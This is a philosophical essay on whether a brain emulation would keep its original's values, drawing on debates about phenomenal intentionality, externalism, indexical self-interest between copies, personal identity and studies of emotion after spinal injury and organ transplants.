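Some philosophers give experience a much larger role. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that how a conscious desire feels makes it a desire for one thing rather than another. They think feelings can't be separated from the content of thoughts, although many philosophers had assumed the two were distinct. The content of a belief is what would have to be the case for it to be true, and the content of a wish is what would have to happen for it to be fulfilled.

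They argue mainly from introspection. Thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from wondering whether they do. "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same whether you take it as a complaint about guests or about having to visit family, but hearing it feels different in each case. They conclude that how a thought feels depends on both its kind (such as believing or wondering) and its content.

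They then define phenomenal duplicates as two creatures whose experience is exactly alike throughout their existence. Your duplicate might be a brain in a vat that has never had a body. Suppose you see a picture hanging crooked. The brain in the vat has no picture in front of it, but it has the same experience, and that experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there. If you come home late from a party and hope that your spouse isn't angry, the brain in the vat really does hope so too, even though it has no spouse.

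Loar's *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* defends a similar view with a case about lemons. Someone shows you a series of lemons that look the same, and you think "that's yellow" of each. Afterwards you learn that some were hallucinations. It is natural to say that all your thoughts presented their objects in the same way, even though some had no object. Loar accepts that what a thought actually refers to depends partly on the outside world, but on his view an isolated brain would share with you the way your thoughts seem to point at things.

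If this is right, an emulation with the original's experience has all of the original's conscious wishes. When the original thinks of a sister with a rush of love, the emulation's matching feeling is also a conscious desire for a sister to be well, whatever the emulation runs on. Horgan and Tienson's view implies that a digital copy could not have different conscious concerns while everything felt the same, whereas the commenter in Byrnes's thread thought it would immediately have different concerns.

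Horgan and Tienson's view is about conscious states, so it doesn't let us infer a person's values from what they experience in a quiet hour. Suppose that Martin and Paul both go to their friend's wedding, feel the same warmth towards him, and think that they would never let him down. On this view, both men have the same wish at that moment, and Martin is as sincere as Paul. Martin could still sell the secret a year later. Two people who share every conscious wish have a great deal in common, but loyalty also depends on what a person does when being loyal means giving something up.

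Horgan and Tienson add that how a thought feels determines its content only in a creature with a sufficiently rich network of "actual and possible" mental states. If possible states matter, then the content of a wish depends partly on something outside the experience of having it.

Werner (2015) argues in *Character (Alone) Doesn't Count* that two beliefs can feel exactly alike and have different contents. Oscar speaks English. Twin-Oscar speaks a language that differs from English only in that "red" means crimson and "crimson" means red. Both men picture the flag of Nepal, attend to its background colour, and say to themselves that it is "crimson". Oscar believes that the background is crimson, but Twin-Oscar believes only that it is red. Werner holds that these beliefs feel the same. Since crimson is a shade of red, the same mental picture suits both, and the inner voice makes the same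 sounds.

Horgan and Tienson had already written that people experience words as meaning something, so they can reply that "crimson" feels different to a man who means red by it. Werner allows that some people may have this extra feeling. But the claim is supposed to hold for every possible mind, so one person without the feeling would refute it. When Werner asked several people to reflect on such beliefs, about half described them much as Werner does. This is weak evidence, although Horgan and Tienson's own case also depends on what people report when they introspect.

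Another reply is that the difference comes from the communities where the two men learned to speak, so it is not the kind of content that experience was supposed to determine. Werner answers that a similar example can be constructed for any pair of ideas where one is a more specific version of the other, such as isosceles triangle and triangle, or achy and painful. If experience determines none of these ideas, it determines little content.

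The most important reply is that Oscar and Twin-Oscar are not phenomenal duplicates. As children they heard different words when adults showed them red things, and if they looked at the Canadian flag now, they would use different words for the maple leaf in their inner speech. Werner concedes this, but the point of the example is that the contents of their beliefs then depend on their past or on what they would experience in other cases, and not only on how the beliefs feel at the time. The example therefore doesn't count against the claim about whole lifetimes, but it does seem to refute the claim about single moments.

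Two people could have the same experience and still adopt different values, because they learned different meanings for the same word. Suppose two women each picture opening the door to a stranger in the rain, and each resolves to be "hospitable". The first means welcoming guests, but the second grew up in a place where people use the word for kindness in general. If a stranger's car breaks down miles from either woman's house, only the second woman has resolved to help. A good emulation would not differ from its original in this way, because it would include whatever changes learning to speak had made to the original's brain.

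Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that even a lifetime of experience determines what someone thinks. In their example, a man believes that there will be meatloaf for dinner, but he has to stay late at work and never experiences anything that shows whether he was right. Horgan and Tienson can say that he understands what it would be like to check. Bailey and Richards reply that experiences he never had cannot help to show that his actual experience determined the content of his belief. This man is in much the same position as Martin would be if the newspaper had never phoned.

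Horgan and Tienson could insist that a belief about meatloaf has its own feeling, beyond any mental image of a plate. Bailey and Richards ask how there could be enough of these feelings, since there is no limit to the thoughts a person could have. The feelings would have to combine as the parts of a sentence do, and Bailey and Richards suspect that the content of a thought would then explain its feeling, rather than the reverse. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Horgan and Tienson's view, because nobody knows much about how such feelings would combine.

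### A duplicate that feels nothing

Values can differ, then, while experience stays the same. Whether a mind could have values without any experience is a separate question. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a functional duplicate that feels nothing. Chalmers's arguments make it unlikely that an emulation would be a zombie, but Seth or Tononi may be right that it would. A zombie emulation of Paul would turn down the fifty thousand pounds just as Paul did, and would talk about friendship if someone asked why.

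On the reward-based theory, the zombie wants to protect the friend, because its workings treat the friend's welfare as a reward in learning. The action-based theory implies the same, provided the zombie has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which a creature wants something if it shows enough of the usual signs of wanting it. The zombie shows nearly all of these signs. It acts for the friend, pays attention to news of him, and calls him a good man.

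Bailey and Richards point out that even if Horgan and Tienson are right that the same experience always brings the same content, a creature with different experience, or none, might still have the same content. Horgan and Tienson clearly don't want zombies to share our thoughts, but they would need a further argument to rule that out.

Strawson and Smithies both argue against zombie values, but Strawson makes the stronger claim. Strawson holds that only a conscious being's states can be about anything, so a zombie has no desires and its talk of friendship is meaningless. Smithies relies on the narrower claim that wanting requires the capacity for pleasure.

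In support, Smithies uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, although he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason to turn on radios. Smithies adds that real desires do give people reasons, so the man does not want to turn on radios. On Smithies's account, the man lacks this desire because he takes no pleasure in the idea, and a zombie also lacks such pleasure.

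But the man with the radios lacks much more than pleasure. His urge to turn them on is unconnected to anything else he thinks or does. He has no opinion about what radios are for, and nothing in his life would go worse if they all stayed off. The zombie's refusal to betray its friend, by contrast, fits with many other things about it, including its memories of the friend and its plans for next summer. It is hard to tell how much of the strangeness of Quinn's example comes from the missing pleasure and how much from the missing connections.

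Chalmers has imagined "Vulcans", who are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or other emotion. According to Smithies, they too have no desires, which is an awkward result for his theory. Suppose that a Vulcan doctor has spent thirty years trying to eradicate malaria and can explain exactly why. Smithies could say that she, like Feldman's dutiful man, acts on a belief about what is right. But a belief that has guided someone's life for thirty years looks very much like a value. If the doctor can have values without pleasure, then the zombie's lack of pleasure doesn't show that it has no values, and the case against its having them has to rest on Strawson's stronger claim that unconscious states are not about anything.

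That claim is hard to settle because the zombie's states do everything Paul's beliefs do except feel like something. The dispute doesn't affect whether the zombie would sell the secret to a newspaper, since the zombie would do whatever Paul would do, but it might matter to the friend. Arpaly and Schroeder explain love in terms of desires that need not involve feeling, so on their view the zombie could love the friend, while on Smithies's view it would keep his secret without caring about him.

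## Are the emulation's values about the same people and things, including itself?

Paul is loyal to one particular friend. If he met a stranger who looked and sounded just like the friend, Paul would owe him no loyalty, even if he mistook him for the friend. So to know whether an emulation has the original's values, we need to know which people and things it cares about, as well as how much it cares.

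Suppose Ruth has a daughter, Nell, and a laboratory makes a perfect emulation of Ruth's brain without harming Ruth. The emulation wakes up and thinks "I love my daughter" and "I want to live", with the same feelings Ruth would have had. The daughter in the first thought could be Nell, someone else or nobody. The wish to live seems to be about the emulation, which did not exist when Ruth formed that wish.

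### Twin Earth

In the 1970s several philosophers argued that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head, a view now known as externalism. The best-known argument for it is in Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, Oscar lives on Earth and an exact duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth. They have the same thoughts and feelings when they talk about "water", but Oscar is talking about H2O and his duplicate is talking about XYZ. If someone had brought Oscar a jug of XYZ, he would have mistakenly called it water.

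Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains that other philosophers soon extended it to beliefs and desires, because we use the same words to report what people believe and want. When Oscar and his duplicate are thirsty, Oscar wants water and his duplicate wants XYZ.

The argument is easier to accept when it is about people. Ruth's duplicate on Twin Earth also has a daughter called Nell, and the two mothers feel exactly the same, but each loves a different girl. If both girls were drowning and Ruth knew which was which, she would swim to her own. Putnam similarly argues that, in the ordinary sense, you can be jealous of someone only if that person exists, so jealousy involves more than a state of your own mind.

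Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) applies the idea to social surroundings. A man with arthritis in his wrists tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the man living the same life, with the same pains and the same words going through his head, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. There, his belief is true, but it is not about arthritis. If he also decided to leave his savings to "arthritis research", he would be deciding to fund different work in each community, although nothing inside him would differ.

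Some philosophers reject these conclusions. Tim Crane objects that the man would respond to everything in the same way in both communities, so he must have the same concept in both, and in the first he is using the wrong word for it. Katalin Farkas, in *Phenomenal Intentionality without Compromise* (2008), accepts that duplicates think about different things but denies that this makes their thoughts different. If Farkas and a duplicate each think "my mother loves orchids", they have the same thought, and it is about different women only because they have different mothers. Similarly, the thought that the inventor of bifocals was a man is about Benjamin Franklin, but it would have been about Deborah Franklin if she had invented them.

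On Farkas's view, Ruth and her duplicate have the same value with different objects, and on Burge's they have different values. Either way, Ruth loves Nell and her duplicate loves a different girl. Even Horgan and Tienson, who think that how a thought feels determines its content, accept that duplicates can be thinking about different people. So whether an emulation of Ruth loves Nell depends on how it is connected to her. Even if its experience matched Ruth's perfectly, it could love a different girl or none.

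### Swampman and the scan

Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* describes the most extreme case of a missing connection. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thinks Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because it never met them. He also thinks its words mean nothing, because it never learned them, and that it has no thoughts. By this reasoning, a swamp replica of Ruth would not love Nell, even while tucking her into bed.

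The claim that Swampman's affection is not for Davidson's friends is more plausible than the claim that Swampman has no thoughts at all, which is hard to believe. Davidson compares mental states to sunburn, which only the sun can cause. An identical red patch with another cause is not sunburn. Similarly, Swampman's warm feelings match Davidson's, but Davidson's friends did not cause them.

The emulation's feelings have the right cause. Over nine years, Nell's face and voice changed the connections in Ruth's brain, the laboratory scanned those connections, and engineers built the emulation from the scan. If Ruth had had a different daughter, the emulation would have had different memories. Swampman, by contrast, would have been the same whatever Davidson's friends had been like, because it resembled him only by luck.

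The emulation seems able to think about Nell from the start, though a strict follower of Davidson might reply that it is also new and has never met anyone. Davidson accepts that an artificial creature could think, but he says in a footnote that Swampman needs time to acquire a history of its own, and perhaps the emulation does too. This seems too strict, because people can think about a great-grandmother they never met when letters and family stories connect them to her, and a scan of Ruth's brain preserves far more about Nell than any letter could. If remembering an event requires having been there, the emulation may not strictly remember Nell's birth, but it can still love her.

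The word "my" causes a smaller problem. According to Farkas, the philosopher John Searle holds that a thought about "my mother" always includes the thinker in its content. If the emulation is not Ruth, "my daughter" doesn't fit anyone, because the emulation has never had a child. But Ruth's love doesn't depend on that description. If she learned that the hospital had given her the wrong baby nine years ago, she would go on loving the girl she had brought up. Similarly, the emulation could learn that Nell is not literally its daughter and love her just as much.

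The connection could fail in places if the emulation were imperfect. Suppose the scan missed some of Ruth's memories and the engineers filled the gap with typical ones. The emulation might then fondly remember a week at the seaside with Nell that never happened. That memory would be no better connected to Nell than Swampman's memories are to Davidson's friends, even if the rest of the emulation's love for her were copied accurately.

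### Twenty years with a virtual daughter

Now suppose nobody tells the emulation that it is an emulation. It wakes in a virtual copy of Ruth's house, where a virtual girl looks and talks just like Nell. When the girl is late home from school on the first day, the emulation worries about the real Nell, because its memories are of her and it mistakes the virtual girl for her. After twenty years with the virtual girl, it is less clear which of the two the emulation is worrying about.

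Philosophers have discussed a similar problem under the name "slow switching". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a case in which government agents move Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O. But externalists think that after he has spent years drinking XYZ, which the locals call "water", and talking about it with them, his word comes to refer to XYZ. Oscar can't detect the change by examining his own thoughts, because he would use the new meaning to describe them. Something similar can happen to an American who settles in London. "Chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings in British and American English, so the American may gradually come to mean a different plant by "endive".

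Philosophers disagree about what happens to Oscar's old concept. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Variations on Slow Switching*, says that most discussions assume the new concept replaces it. Others think Oscar keeps both, so his childhood memories are still about H2O but he asks for XYZ when he orders water from a waiter. Jane Heal suggests that the switch is complete when samples from the new planet have become his standard for what counts as water. In the first few days, he would still explain what he means by pointing both to the glass in front of him and to last week's bath on Earth. Sanford Goldberg suggests that we should normally interpret Oscar's words by his present surroundings, except in cases such as when he means to report a particular event on Earth. The case for an exception is stronger if Oscar would reject the new interpretation after learning he had been moved.

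The emulation's general interests will probably shift. If it has loved growing virtual roses for twenty years, they are by now a large part of what it means by "roses". Its moral vocabulary could also shift, in the way Burge describes. If it lived among emulations who used "death" only for the loss of someone's last backup, its lifelong wish to prevent deaths might slowly become a wish to prevent something much rarer.

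Love for a person is different, because it is for one individual and not for anything that resembles a sample. When the emulation thinks about the night Nell was born, it is thinking of one night in one hospital, and the virtual girl wasn't there. If somebody told it the truth, it would surely ask what had happened to the real Nell. By Goldberg's test, its old love is still for her. It has probably come to love the virtual girl as well. Similarly, a man whose wife secretly changed places with her twin thirty years ago might now love two women while thinking there is only one.

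Chalmers argues in his book *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real. On his view, a virtual table is a digital object, made of data in a computer, that has real effects on the people who use it. If this is right, an emulation living in a virtual world would still value real things. The garden it tends exists, and if other emulations visit, its friendships are with real people. But even if the virtual girl is real, she is not Nell. If Nell needs money for university and the emulation spends it all on the virtual girl, Nell gets nothing. And if the girl is a puppet with no mind, the emulation is wrong to think she loves it back, which matters enormously to it.

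These problems arise because someone has deceived the emulation. An emulation that knew where it was could tell the two girls apart and could ring Nell on her birthday.

### What "me" refers to

John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) opens with Perry following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail gets thicker each time round, and he finally realises that he is the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. But as Ted Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, something about his beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail.

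His belief had changed to "I am making a mess". No description can replace "I" here. Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" would make him check his own trolley only if he knew that he was John Perry. Words like "I" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and when, are called indexicals. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still holds that some of them are essential in the sense he originally meant.

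David Lewis made a similar point about desires in 1979. He thought wanting something for yourself means wanting to have a property, such as being rich. Two people can both want to be rich, and so want the same property, but making one of them rich doesn't satisfy the other's desire. Similarly, Ruth and the emulation can both think "I want to live," but Ruth wants Ruth to live and the emulation wants the emulation to live.

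The idea of oneself can refer to a different person even when it is copied perfectly. A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, an essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, compares this idea to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into its stored data to look. The same number on another computer will lead to different data. The name "Nell", by contrast, refers to the same girl whether Ruth or the emulation uses it.

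The difference matters when Ruth and the emulation have to share something. Suppose they have to divide ten units of money, and each cares only about how much "I" get. Ruth prefers a split that gives her 7 and the emulation 3, while the emulation prefers the reverse. They have the same value, but it leads them to disagree because "I" refers to Ruth when she thinks it and to the emulation when the emulation does. If they both wanted the money for Nell, they would agree to give her all ten units.

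Some kindness towards each other makes the conflict milder without ending it. Say that each of them counts a unit for the other as worth w units for herself or itself. Someone who receives s units then values the split at

s + w(10 − s) = 10w + (1 − w)s

If w is less than 1, this increases with s, so each of them still wants the larger share. If w is a half, Ruth values the 7 to 3 split at 8.5 and the emulation values it at 6.5, so the gap between them has halved from 4 to 2. The conflict disappears only when w reaches 1 and each cares as much about the other as about herself or itself. (This assumes that every unit is worth as much as the last. If extra units matter less and less, each may settle for something closer to half, but will still want more than half.)

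The original and the emulation can also have this kind of conflict when they love the same person. The ten units might be evenings with Nell. Both want Nell to be happy, but each also wants to be the one who reads her a bedtime story.

### Where selfishness comes from

Wei Dai asks how people can be selfish at all, since nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. Dai considers several ways to design a selfish agent, which have different consequences for copies.

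People might care about their own perceptions, such as how much pleasure they feel. Ruth and the emulation would then be rivals over anything that could please only one of them. An agent could instead have a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of itself. Wei Dai says humans don't start out like this, but thinks we may have changed ourselves into something like it. If so, the emulation would inherit Ruth's description of herself. If this described a woman with certain fingerprints, the emulation would want Ruth to have all ten units. If it described anyone with Ruth's memories, neither would mind who got the money.

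Wei Dai also describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone, but stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same things it has. If they worked this way, Ruth and the emulation would care about each other until their experiences differed, perhaps when one saw the clinic ceiling and the other a virtual bedroom. Dai is describing how an ideal agent could work, and there is no evidence that people become selfish this way. One commenter's more ordinary explanation is that people feel only their own pleasures and pains, so they tend to be concerned only about those.

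The ordinary explanation is close to the first design, and another comment on the essay shows an awkward consequence of it. A selfish person is about to be copied, and one of the copies will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. If the person thinks they are equally likely to wake up as either copy, they hope beforehand that the chooser will give the two units away, because giving is worth one unit to them on average and taking is worth half a unit. But after the copying, a selfish chooser takes the one unit. The person therefore has a selfish reason to become less selfish before being copied.

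Ruth might act on this by promising herself, the night before the scan, that she and the emulation will share everything equally. The emulation would wake up remembering the promise and wanting more than half. It would be as likely as Ruth to keep the promise, because it would have her attitude to promises.

### Should Ruth care about the copy?

Derek Parfit thought that people worry too much about whether a future person will be them. Chalmers describes one of the cases behind this view, in which surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies and both work well. It would be awkward to say that the original person is both of the resulting people, because they are different from each other. But the original person has the right kind of psychological connection and continuity with both. Parfit called this relation R, and concluded that it is what matters, rather than identity.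 On this view, the night before the scan, Ruth has as much reason to care about the emulation as about the woman who will wake up in her bed.

That doesn't settle how they should divide the ten units afterwards, when neither of them is the other's future. Parfit also argues, according to the Stanford lecture notes *Never forget where you came from*, that relation R comes in degrees and weakens as our future selves become more distant. We have similar links to other people, through shared memories and feelings. So whatever justifies special concern for our future selves also justifies a less sharp distinction between ourselves and others. Ruth and the emulation share every memory up to the scan, which gives them an unusually good reason to be generous to each other. This is a reason to increase w in the formula, but it does not obviously require w to be 1.

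Parfit's argument is about what people ought to care about, but the emulation will start with whatever Ruth actually thought, and she might not have agreed with him. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that covered teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. In the survey, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% said it was death. If Ruth thought it was death, her emulation would wake up with all her memories of paying the mortgage, convinced that a copy has no claim to the original's house, and then discover that it was the copy.

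If the scan destroys Ruth's brain, the emulation doesn't coexist with the original, but the "I" in its "I want to live" may still refer to someone new. Someone who thinks that uploading is death will say that Ruth wanted Ruth to live and did not get her wish. That view is harder to defend when Dave's brain is replaced gradually. It is hard to believe that any one small step kills Dave, so Chalmers thinks it very plausible that he survives them all. If he does, his wish to live is about the same person throughout. Two emulations could therefore be exactly alike today even though only the one made gradually wants the same person to live as its original did.

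### Human desires without concern for other humans

In *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, Roger Dearnaley expects uploads to have exactly the desires and goals of human beings, but says they would not be aligned with humans or even with one another. Dearnaley uses "aligned" to describe an agent that has no selfish desires and wants only what is best for the people it serves.

Dearnaley argues that humans aren't aligned with one another. Stalin had human desires and was still a disaster for the people he ruled, and people invented locks because they couldn't trust everyone. Dearnaley grants that most people have a conscience, which makes them less dangerous than a machine with an alien goal, but adds that even very good parents aren't completely selfless.

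The ten units support Dearnaley's main point. Ruth and the emulation are as alike as two minds can be, yet they still conflict because each wants more for itself. Two strangers have even less reason to agree. It is a mistake to expect uploads to look after people because they have human values, since an upload can want the same things people want without wanting people to have them.

But no human has ever met Dearnaley's standard, so an upload's failure to meet it is little evidence of how it would treat anyone. Ruth's emulation would look after Nell about as well as Ruth does. The claim that uploads would not be aligned with each other is also weaker for copies of one person. At the start, two emulations of Ruth would support the same charities and both run to help Nell, and would disagree only about what each of them should get. That disagreement would matter more for a ruthless person,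 whose copy would be a rival who knew all her passwords, than for a generous one, whose copy would be an ally.

Dearnaley's argument is compatible with Byrnes's claim that emulations of unusually decent people would be as decent as the originals. Dearnaley worries that uploads could run faster than humans and copy themselves, and that even a very moral person with such powers might start running everyone else's life. A perfect emulation would respond to such power as its original would have, but for nearly everyone we have no idea what that response would be.

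Some of Ruth's values are about her body. She might be proud of her running and want her knees to last. "My knees" works much like "I", since it normally refers to the knees that the thinker feels and moves. An emulation with a virtual body would therefore start by looking after its virtual knees, which need never wear out. If it had no body, the wish might not be about anything. Or, once it knew it was a copy, it might go on hoping that Ruth's knees would last, even though they weren't its own.

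The table lists what copying does to each kind of value at the start, if the emulation is accurate and knows what it is.

| Kind of value | Example | What the emulation's version is about | Does it conflict with Ruth's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | "There should be less suffering" | The same thing as Ruth's | No |
| Person-directed | "I want Nell to be happy" | Nell, because the scan connects the emulation to her | No, unless both also want her company |
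| Self-directed | "I want to live" | The emulation | Yes, if there isn't enough for both |
| Body-directed | "I want my knees to last" | Its virtual knees, Ruth's knees or nothing | Only if both want the use of one body |

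## How much do a person's values depend on the body?

Ruth's wish for her knees to last is about her body. Her love for Nell is about someone else, but it may still depend on Ruth's body. Pregnancy changed Ruth's hormones, and her heart pounds when Nell runs towards a road. An accurate scan would capture the effects of all this on Ruth's brain. But after the scan, the emulation would have no heart or glands unless somebody simulated them, and the commenter in Byrnes's thread doubted that love could survive without them.

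### Causing a value and being part of one

Ruth's values could depend on her body in three ways. Her body may have shaped values that her brain can now keep without it, in which case an accurate copy of her brain would have them too. Her body might also need to keep acting on her brain for her values to last. The emulation would then need a steady supply of bodily signals, which a simulated body could provide. But if Ruth's living body is part of what her love for Nell consists in, the emulation would need more than those signals to have that love.

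In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa warn against inferring that something is part of the mind because it affects the mind, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. In one of their examples, a bowling lane affects the ball's spin, but the lane itself isn't spinning. They were mainly arguing against philosophers who count notebooks and pencils as parts of people's minds, but the warning applies equally to hearts and stomachs.

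Psychologists sometimes come close to mistaking a cause of moral judgement for a part of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, write that the emotion a smell causes "constitutes part of the bodily foundation from which moral responses emerge". In their experiment, people judged stories about wrongdoing while smelling strawberry, fish or plain water. Such an experiment could show that smells change moral judgements, but not that the body's reaction to a smell is part of the judgement.

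The philosopher Andy Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa that a neuron doesn't think on its own any more than a pencil does. Neurons affect one another and together make up a mind, so affecting the brain doesn't rule the body out as part of the mind. Clark is right on this point, but his reply shows only that the body could be part of the mind. It also doesn't help the commenter much. If the body belongs to the mind because of what it does, a simulated body that did the same things could belong to an emulation's mind.

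Testing whether values depend on a living body would require removing the body while keeping every signal to the brain the same, which no study of people has done. An injury or a drug changes the signals that reach the brain, so if values change afterwards, the change in signals could be the reason. Cases where values don't change are more useful, because if people lose part of the body and still care about the same things, that part was not essential to their caring.

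### Does the body have values of its own?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that bodies have values that their brains know nothing about. A thermostat has a goal in that it keeps a house within a range of temperatures, although it feels nothing. Bodies similarly regulate their temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure, and they fight off early cancers in people who never suspect they have them. Miller thinks biologists can discover these goals by studying what each mechanism evolved to do. Since the brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight and 0.5% of their cells, an emulation of the brain alone would leave out nearly everything that Miller wants to count.

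Miller's best examples are conflicts between brain and body. A girl with anorexia says she is too fat to eat, while her heart slows and her blood pressure drops. A student wants to kill himself, although, as Miller puts it, every organ except his brain wants him to live. Miller doesn't always side with the body. He thinks we may want to respect the wishes of a dying patient in terrible pain whose body is still trying to survive. He sees the same kind of conflict when a healthy person wants a brain scan that would kill them.

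The girl's parents want her to eat because they love her and expect her to be glad later, not because her heart wants anything. A value shows in choice, feeling, attention and judgement, and a liver has none of these. Keeping something steady isn't enough to have values, since Ruth's central heating does that too. The gut is a harder case, because it has hundreds of millions of neurons, about as many as a pigeon, and can learn in simple ways. Miller doesn't know whether it is sentient. But even if Ruth's gut wants things, those wants aren't her values, any more than a pigeon's would be.

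Miller's argument doesn't favour biological bodies over computers either. He says that if people uploaded themselves to computers, those computers would be their new bodies and would have needs of their own. An emulation of Ruth would then exchange one set of bodily goals for another, which would not by itself affect what it wanted for Nell. Still, Ruth's brain does receive signals about some of her body's needs through hunger, pain and tiredness, and these could affect what she cares about.

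### Emotion with less feedback from the body

In 1884 the psychologist William James argued that emotions are feelings of changes in the body, so we are afraid because we tremble. If this is right, people whose brains receive little information from their bodies should have weaker emotions. A complete break in the spinal cord provides a partial test, because it blocks most nerve signals from below the injury.

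George Hohmann, a psychologist who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 men with such injuries for *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966). They generally reported that fear, anger and sexual excitement had become weaker, especially in men whose injuries were higher on the spine and cut off more of the body from the brain. Sentimental feelings, such as being moved at a parting, had become stronger. One man said he still shouted when he saw an injustice, but it was "a mental kind of anger" without the old heat.

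Hohmann's method was weak because the men were comparing their present feelings with memories from before their injuries. In *Autonomic Arousal Feedback and Emotional Experience*, Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) compared people who had spinal injuries with people who did not, and did not find the general dulling that Hohmann had described. Many of the injured people reported strong emotions, and some felt certain emotions more strongly than before. The researchers concluded that feedback from the body may intensify emotions but that people can have emotions without much of it.

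Later studies haven't settled the matter. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues on people with complete spinal injuries. They had difficulty rating their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes, but they recognised emotions in faces as well as other people did. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing* describes the human results as mixed, and some studies found no clear change. *Bodily maps of emotions and pain* notes that people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, still experience emotions.

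A few studies are more relevant to values because they examine how people relate to others and to themselves. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025), Guadagni and colleagues found that patients with spinal injuries tended to work out what others were feeling by reasoning rather than by sharing the emotion. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (2012), Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues found that 30 patients felt more detached from their bodies than 16 healthy people did. A father who experienced both changes might notice his daughter's distress in a different way and still be just as determined to do something about it.

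None of these studies measured what people cared about for its own sake. They mostly found a change in how strongly people felt some emotions. Hohmann's angry man still objected to injustice, which suggests that he had kept the value but lost some of the intensity of his anger. An emulation that received only the signals that reached his brain would presumably feel weaker anger too, whereas one with a full set of simulated signals might regain the lost intensity.

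People with spinal injuries still get some feedback from the body, so their cases don't show that people can do without it altogether. Their face and head remain connected to the brain, the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord and still carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and the blood still brings hormones to the brain. An emulation with no simulated body would lose all of these at once, and nobody has ever lived like that.

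### Locked in

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, usually because a stroke has damaged the brainstem. Most communicate by moving their eyes. They are a more extreme case than Byrnes's quadriplegic.

Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association and analysed the answers of 65. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with how much they took part in social life. 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest, but only 7% wished for euthanasia.

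These figures may overstate patients' well-being, because the unhappiest people were perhaps the least likely to reply. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life was stable or had improved. The severity of their disability in 2007 did not predict their quality of life in 2013, and patients who had since needed a feeding tube or developed chronic pain did not fare significantly worse than the rest. This sample is also selective, since it includes only people who survived for six years. But the general finding extends beyond one association. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed the research and report that patients' lives go better than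 carers and relatives tend to assume.

Happiness doesn't show that a patient's values stayed the same, because he could be happy because he stopped caring about what he lost. The answers about relationships are better evidence, since it is hard to be satisfied with a marriage without caring about one's spouse. The surveys therefore support Byrnes's claim that people who cannot move can still love. But like the quadriplegic, these patients still have living bodies, and many can feel touch and pain.

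### Somebody else's heart

Some heart transplant recipients say they took on the donor's tastes or character. If this were common, an emulation of Ruth's brain might lack something her heart contributed.

For *Does changing the heart mean changing personality?* (1992), Benjamin Bunzel and colleagues asked 47 heart transplant recipients in Vienna whether their personality had changed. Of the recipients, 79% said it had not, and another 15% said it had but attributed the change to having nearly died. Only three people thought the new heart had changed them. The best-known evidence that a new heart can change someone comes from Pearsall, Schwartz and Russek (2002), who collected ten cases in which a recipient's changes, for example in food, music or sexual preferences, seemed to match the donor's life.

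Ten chosen cases are very weak evidence. It seems remarkable when someone starts to like classical music after a transplant and the donor played the violin, but nobody counts the recipients whose new interests didn't match their donors'. *Personality Changes Associated with Organ Transplants* (Carter et al., 2024) reports a survey of 23 people with new hearts and 24 with other new organs. Of these, 89% reported some change in personality, and the proportion was about the same for hearts as for other organs. People who had noticed a change may well have been more likely to answer the online survey. The study also didn't compare them with people who had been just as ill and recovered without a transplant.

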